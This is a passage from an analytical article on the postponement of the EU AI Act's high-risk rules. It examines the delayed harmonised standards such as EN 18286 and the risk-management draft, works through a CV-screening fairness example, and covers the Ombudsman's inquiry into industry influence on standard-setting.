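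In its proposal, the Commission announced guidelines on much of what a provider needs to know, including which systems count as high-risk, how to apply the requirements, when a modified system needs a new assessment, and how to monitor a system after sale. The final law sets deadlines for some of them. Guidance on combining the Act with existing product laws is due by 1 August 2027. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start.

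Guidelines are a weaker substitute than common specifications because they carry no presumption of conformity. The fallback would therefore leave companies and authorities close to Pouget's second outcome, applying the Act's general wording case by case, though with more advice than he assumed.

The amending law also adds to the standards organisations' work. Under its preamble, the Commission should request further standards, based on the AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. Drafters can hardly finish these before the original AI standards are complete.

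### The dispute over the reasons

Recital 2 of the amending law lists both the delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities and systems for checking products as causes of the heavier burden on companies. Recital 40, which justifies the new dates, adds that common specifications and "alternative guidance", both the Commission's responsibility, were also late. It states that the delays threatened the effective start of the rules and risked a significant rise in costs, but it does not mention any doubt about whether the standards can be written.

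Caroli thought the debate blamed the standards too much. They are voluntary, so the high-risk rules could legally apply without them, but the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. She concluded that the member states' delays mattered more. She was right about the law, but the Commission's mechanism suggests that it treated the lack of standards and guidance as the main obstacle. The decision to start the rules would have depended on support for companies and would not have required the national authorities to be ready.

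Supporters of the Omnibus present it as a necessary repair. The law firm Kennedys points out in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal changed timing and procedure but not the substantive obligations for high-risk systems. This is less true of the final law, because Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach, so that equivalent requirements will come through the EU's machinery law. For Annex III systems, however, the essential requirements are almost unchanged. Lawmakers who accepted Pouget's doubts about feasibility would have had reason to change the requirements as well as the dates. But they may not have considered the question, so their decision to change little besides the dates is weak evidence about whether he was right.

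Critics saw the delay as a concession to industry. The sequence of events gives them some support, since the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, then proposed one in November after months of lobbying. American pressure was also growing, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt US companies. The Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a wider programme to cut regulatory burdens and make Europe more competitive. But the standards also missed their second deadline between July and November, so the timing is equally consistent with a delay prompted by late standards. Companies did not get everything they wanted, because the delay was shorter than two years and left out general-purpose models. The two motives are compatible, since the late standards gave the Commission a justification for a delay that many companies wanted anyway.

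Some opponents of delay accepted that the original timetable was too tight. Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that his office had warned about the deadlines during the original negotiations. He still thought it would be worse for the EU to appear to abandon its plans at the first sign of opposition. According to Dataconomy, the MEP Kim van Sparrentak argued that enforcing the Act would make AI systems safer and so encourage people to use them. Virkkunen acknowledged that the debate had created uncertainty about the dates, which had made companies less willing to engage with the process.

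Regulators could also have taken the milder option of leaving the law unchanged and enforcing the AI Act leniently in its first months. The lawyer Eduardo Ustaran recalled that data protection authorities had shown some tolerance after the EU's highest court struck down the arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. This approach would have kept pressure on the companies but left them relying on the goodwill of authorities that some countries had not yet set up.

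The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considered the postponement a missed opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, she argued that the Act's main problems are in its design. The same general standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, but a standard that suits one of these may be almost useless in another. Assessors qualified under several laws at once are scarce. A provider that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard might still be waiting for it at the end of 2027. Raposo also thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that uncertainty favours companies with enough money and lawyers to cope with it.

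Her objection to general standards resembles Pouget's later advice to adapt them to each domain, but it does not depend on his claim about neural networks. Her prediction about waiting looks plausible given the available forecasts. If the remaining standards arrive at the end of April 2027, companies will have about seven months before the Annex III rules apply, but those that Kilian and colleagues interviewed estimated that they need 12 months for a single standard.

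## What the first standard and the drafts require

### EN 18286 on quality management

By December 2026, JTC 21 had finished one of the standards the Commission had requested, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, and had sent several others out for comment. These texts allow a first check of Pouget's main claim, that nobody could write adequate standards for neural networks in high-risk uses.

The public enquiry on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed the vote because too few countries were in favour, both by number and by population. That ruled out the new shortcut, so the revised text went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation,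 the standard was approved on 12 July and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

The standard describes how a provider should organise itself. The enquiry draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), requires a written strategy for complying with the Act, clear responsibilities, competent staff and documented procedures for design, testing, data and suppliers. The provider must also monitor its systems after sale and report serious incidents. In this draft, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in the general standard ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. Some details may have changed after the 1,288 comments.

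CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", but also that it mainly helps with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Article 17 is not one of the essential requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so a provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its product is accurate, robust or safe.

The draft has a clause on verification and validation. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements specified for it. Validation means also checking that those requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. But someone has to specify the requirements first. Suppose a company tests its hiring program only by checking whether it agrees with past recruiters. Even if the company plans the test, assigns trained staff and files the results properly, the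 program may still repeat the recruiters' prejudices.

For the essential requirements themselves, the draft offers providers four routes: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or technical solutions of their own. Its example of the last is a maker of fall detectors that relies on a method developed in-house. In December 2026 providers still could not use the first two routes, because the Commission had cited no standard for the essential requirements and adopted no common specifications. The draft nevertheless states that the essential requirements support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards".

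The citation is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be with the remaining standards, because the Commission's checklist favours requirements on the product, while Article 17 is about the company. The Commission did reject the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. It told the Ombudsman that ISO/IEC 42001 uses a different concept of risk and has other objectives.

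### The unfinished drafts

The remaining standards cover the essential requirements, so they are more directly relevant to Pouget's claim. All of them were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament. A "pr" before a standard's number means it is a draft.

| Document | Subject | Progress by December 2026 | Who sets the tests and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 | The provider, unless another standard does |
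| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026, publication forecast for March 2027 | The provider, following a prescribed process |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | Concerns records, not performance |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development | Open |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development | Open |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development | Open |
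| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 | Open, with measures "where appropriate" |

The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, and judges what remains against its own criteria. Annexes give examples of hazards and advice on setting criteria for fundamental rights. The testing clause covers test plans, trials in real conditions, and reports in about three of the draft's 71 pages, which leaves little room for methods suited to different kinds of system. In Germany, the enquiry on this draft did not end until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

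The committee left the draft's risk levels for someone else to set, which it might have done even if neural networks were easy to test. ISO 14971, the established risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves them out, in almost the same words, and it applies to syringes as well as software. Medical engineers can work with this because many narrower standards set limits and test methods for particular devices, but AI has few equivalents so far.

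Logging is a more promising subject for an exact standard, since an inspector can check whether a log contains the required entries. Pouget also called rules on record-keeping invaluable. But the draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, has apparently become narrower. In 2025 Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but its title now mentions only logging. The committee may have moved transparency and human oversight to a separate document. Both matter for Pouget's argument, because the Act relies on them where nobody can guarantee a system's behaviour.

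The cybersecurity draft has progressed since December 2025, when its drafters were rewriting it completely. Its scope, in CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on AI systems "where appropriate", closely following the wording of Article 15 of the Act. The scope alone does not show whether the draft contains tests that an outside laboratory could repeat.

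The best guide to the requirements for accuracy, robustness, datasets and bias is what the Commission's own scientists expected. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief that gives its seven authors' views and not the Commission's, called for standards that were prescriptive, clear and focused on products, rather than mere guidance. It said providers should have to show through testing that their precautions work. But it acknowledged that it might be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to say exactly how to measure robustness. General standards should instead ensure that whatever metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

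The Commission's scientists had given up on universal thresholds before most of the drafts existed. They wanted rules for choosing a test that were strict enough that a provider could not defend a bad choice. This target is lower than the one Pouget had in mind, but still demanding. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main complaints was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* that the finished standards might still not cover the Act practically and comprehensively.

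Providers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, but it carries no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

### What a provider of CV-screening software could learn

Consider a company that sells a neural network for ranking job applications and has to meet the essential requirements from 2 December 2027.

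The company could learn much about procedure from EN 18286 and the risk management draft. It would have to define the program's purpose and consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer automatically rejecting everyone below a certain score. It would have to list hazards, such as lower scores for women or people with career gaps, and judge their severity by considering how many people the program affects and whether the harm can be undone. It would also need a test plan, a record of its decisions and a system for monitoring complaints after sale. If the program broke legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, that would count as a serious incident. The company could also consult applicants' representatives, using the procedures in an annex to the quality management draft.

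The provider could not learn from the same documents whether the program is good enough to sell. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and the program shortlists 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The women's shortlisting rate is 15 percent and the men's is 20 percent, a ratio of 0.75. A provider that had decided in advance to accept no ratio below 0.8 would have to improve the program. A competitor that had settled on 0.7, and documented its reasons, could keep the program as it is. Both would have set criteria and applied them, as the draft's scope requires.

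The competitor's criteria must be objective, and the draft has an annex on the evidence for them. The company must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and equality law applies whatever the standard allows. But an inspector who disagreed with the figure of 0.7 would find no other figure in the general documents. Those documents also don't specify how many applications to test, which groups to compare, or whether to compare rates of shortlisting or of wrongful rejection. The standards on bias and datasets could specify some of these details when they are ready.

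American employers have had such a figure since 1978, when federal guidelines on hiring tests made a ratio below four fifths a warning sign. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, a 2026 essay in Just Security, notes that officials wrote those guidelines for pencil-and-paper tests and have never produced a version that fits machine learning. But anyone can calculate the ratio for a neural network without understanding how the network works, so the number missing from the European drafts is a poor example of what Pouget thought impossible. His point applies better to concluding from a good result on 2,000 test applications that the program will also treat next year's applicants fairly, in a different industry and with differently worded CVs.

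### Are process standards enough?

Bisconti argues that no single threshold makes sense everywhere, and would leave thresholds to separate profiles for each sector. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

He acknowledges that technical obstacles remained in February 2026, so the basic problem Pouget described had not gone away. Benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. For many systems, no explanation of the inner workings is good enough to serve as an engineering proof of safety.

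Bisconti draws a different conclusion because he requires less of a test. The Commission's checklist requires tests to be reproducible, and he proposes to call a test reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled changes, even when individual outputs differ from run to run. A laboratory could run the hiring program repeatedly on the same applications, with small changes of wording, and report the gap between men and women with a margin of error. A second laboratory would check whether it got a similar gap. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could require a gradual release with close monitoring.

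This plausibly answers Pouget's objection that nobody can check the result. It does much less to answer his objection that tests catch only the failures somebody has foreseen. Bisconti would have independent teams attack the system and would update the tests regularly. That should find more failures, but it cannot show that none remain, and he does not claim that it can. The disagreement is about whether such evidence can make a residual risk "acceptable" under the Act. For a narrow system with good monitoring, it seems reasonable to think that it sometimes can.

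The scheme also depends on sector profiles, most of which do not exist. Medical device makers already have specialised committees that could write one. Hiring software has no comparable tradition of product standards, so the CV-screening company might wait a long time for its numbers.

The Just Security essay takes the opposing view, that a rule works only if a regulator can use it to judge a provider against "something other than the provider's own choices". If no published rule defines an acceptable error rate, courts and regulators have little to consult except the provider's internal documents, which gradually come to define what the law means. The essay's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The essay suggests that an external limit on errors might have forced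 an earlier correction. That may be true, but Dutch officials also enforced the benefits rules extremely harshly, which no software standard would have prevented.

The essay is mostly about what happens while standards are missing, but the objection also applies, perhaps more strongly, to a finished standard that leaves the thresholds open. Without a standard, a provider has to defend its choices to the authorities. If the Commission cites the risk management standard in its present form, a provider that followed it would have a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, even where the provider had set the acceptable level of risk itself. This would come close to Pouget's first outcome, in which weak standards give dangerous systems official approval.

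The Commission could refuse to cite EN 18228. Under its checklist, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and a limit of 0.7 chosen because the product reaches 0.75 looks arbitrary. But officials may decide that the rules for setting criteria are strict enough, much as the JRC brief envisaged. Their decision will be far better evidence about Pouget's claim than the citation of EN 18286.

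### Industry influence and the Ombudsman's decision

Pouget thought weak standards were especially likely if the EU left the work to organisations with large industry interests. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the Commission had failed to make the process open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish meeting minutes and the affiliations of the experts involved, and to make consultants name their clients.

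The Commission replied that companies' technical knowledge was indispensable, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers. It also cited the survey a JTC 21 task group had started in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey is limited evidence because it was a questionnaire, the Commission has no official figures to check it against, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. Counting experts also reveals little about who does the drafting. Still, the complaint's picture of corporate control is too simple. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management, and the European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every group.

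In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions remained about public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but it had not decided whether this extends to the documents produced in drafting them. The Commission argued that it does not, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited.

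The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the summary of the decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission held the standards bodies to account and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

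The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that industry shapes the content of the standards. The drafts let companies set their own thresholds, which companies presumably want. But the Commission's scientists had also expected, for technical reasons, that providers would choose many of them. Without the minutes and affiliations that Corporate Europe Observatory asked for, outsiders can hardly tell whether the drafters gave more weight to companies' wishes or to the technical reasons.
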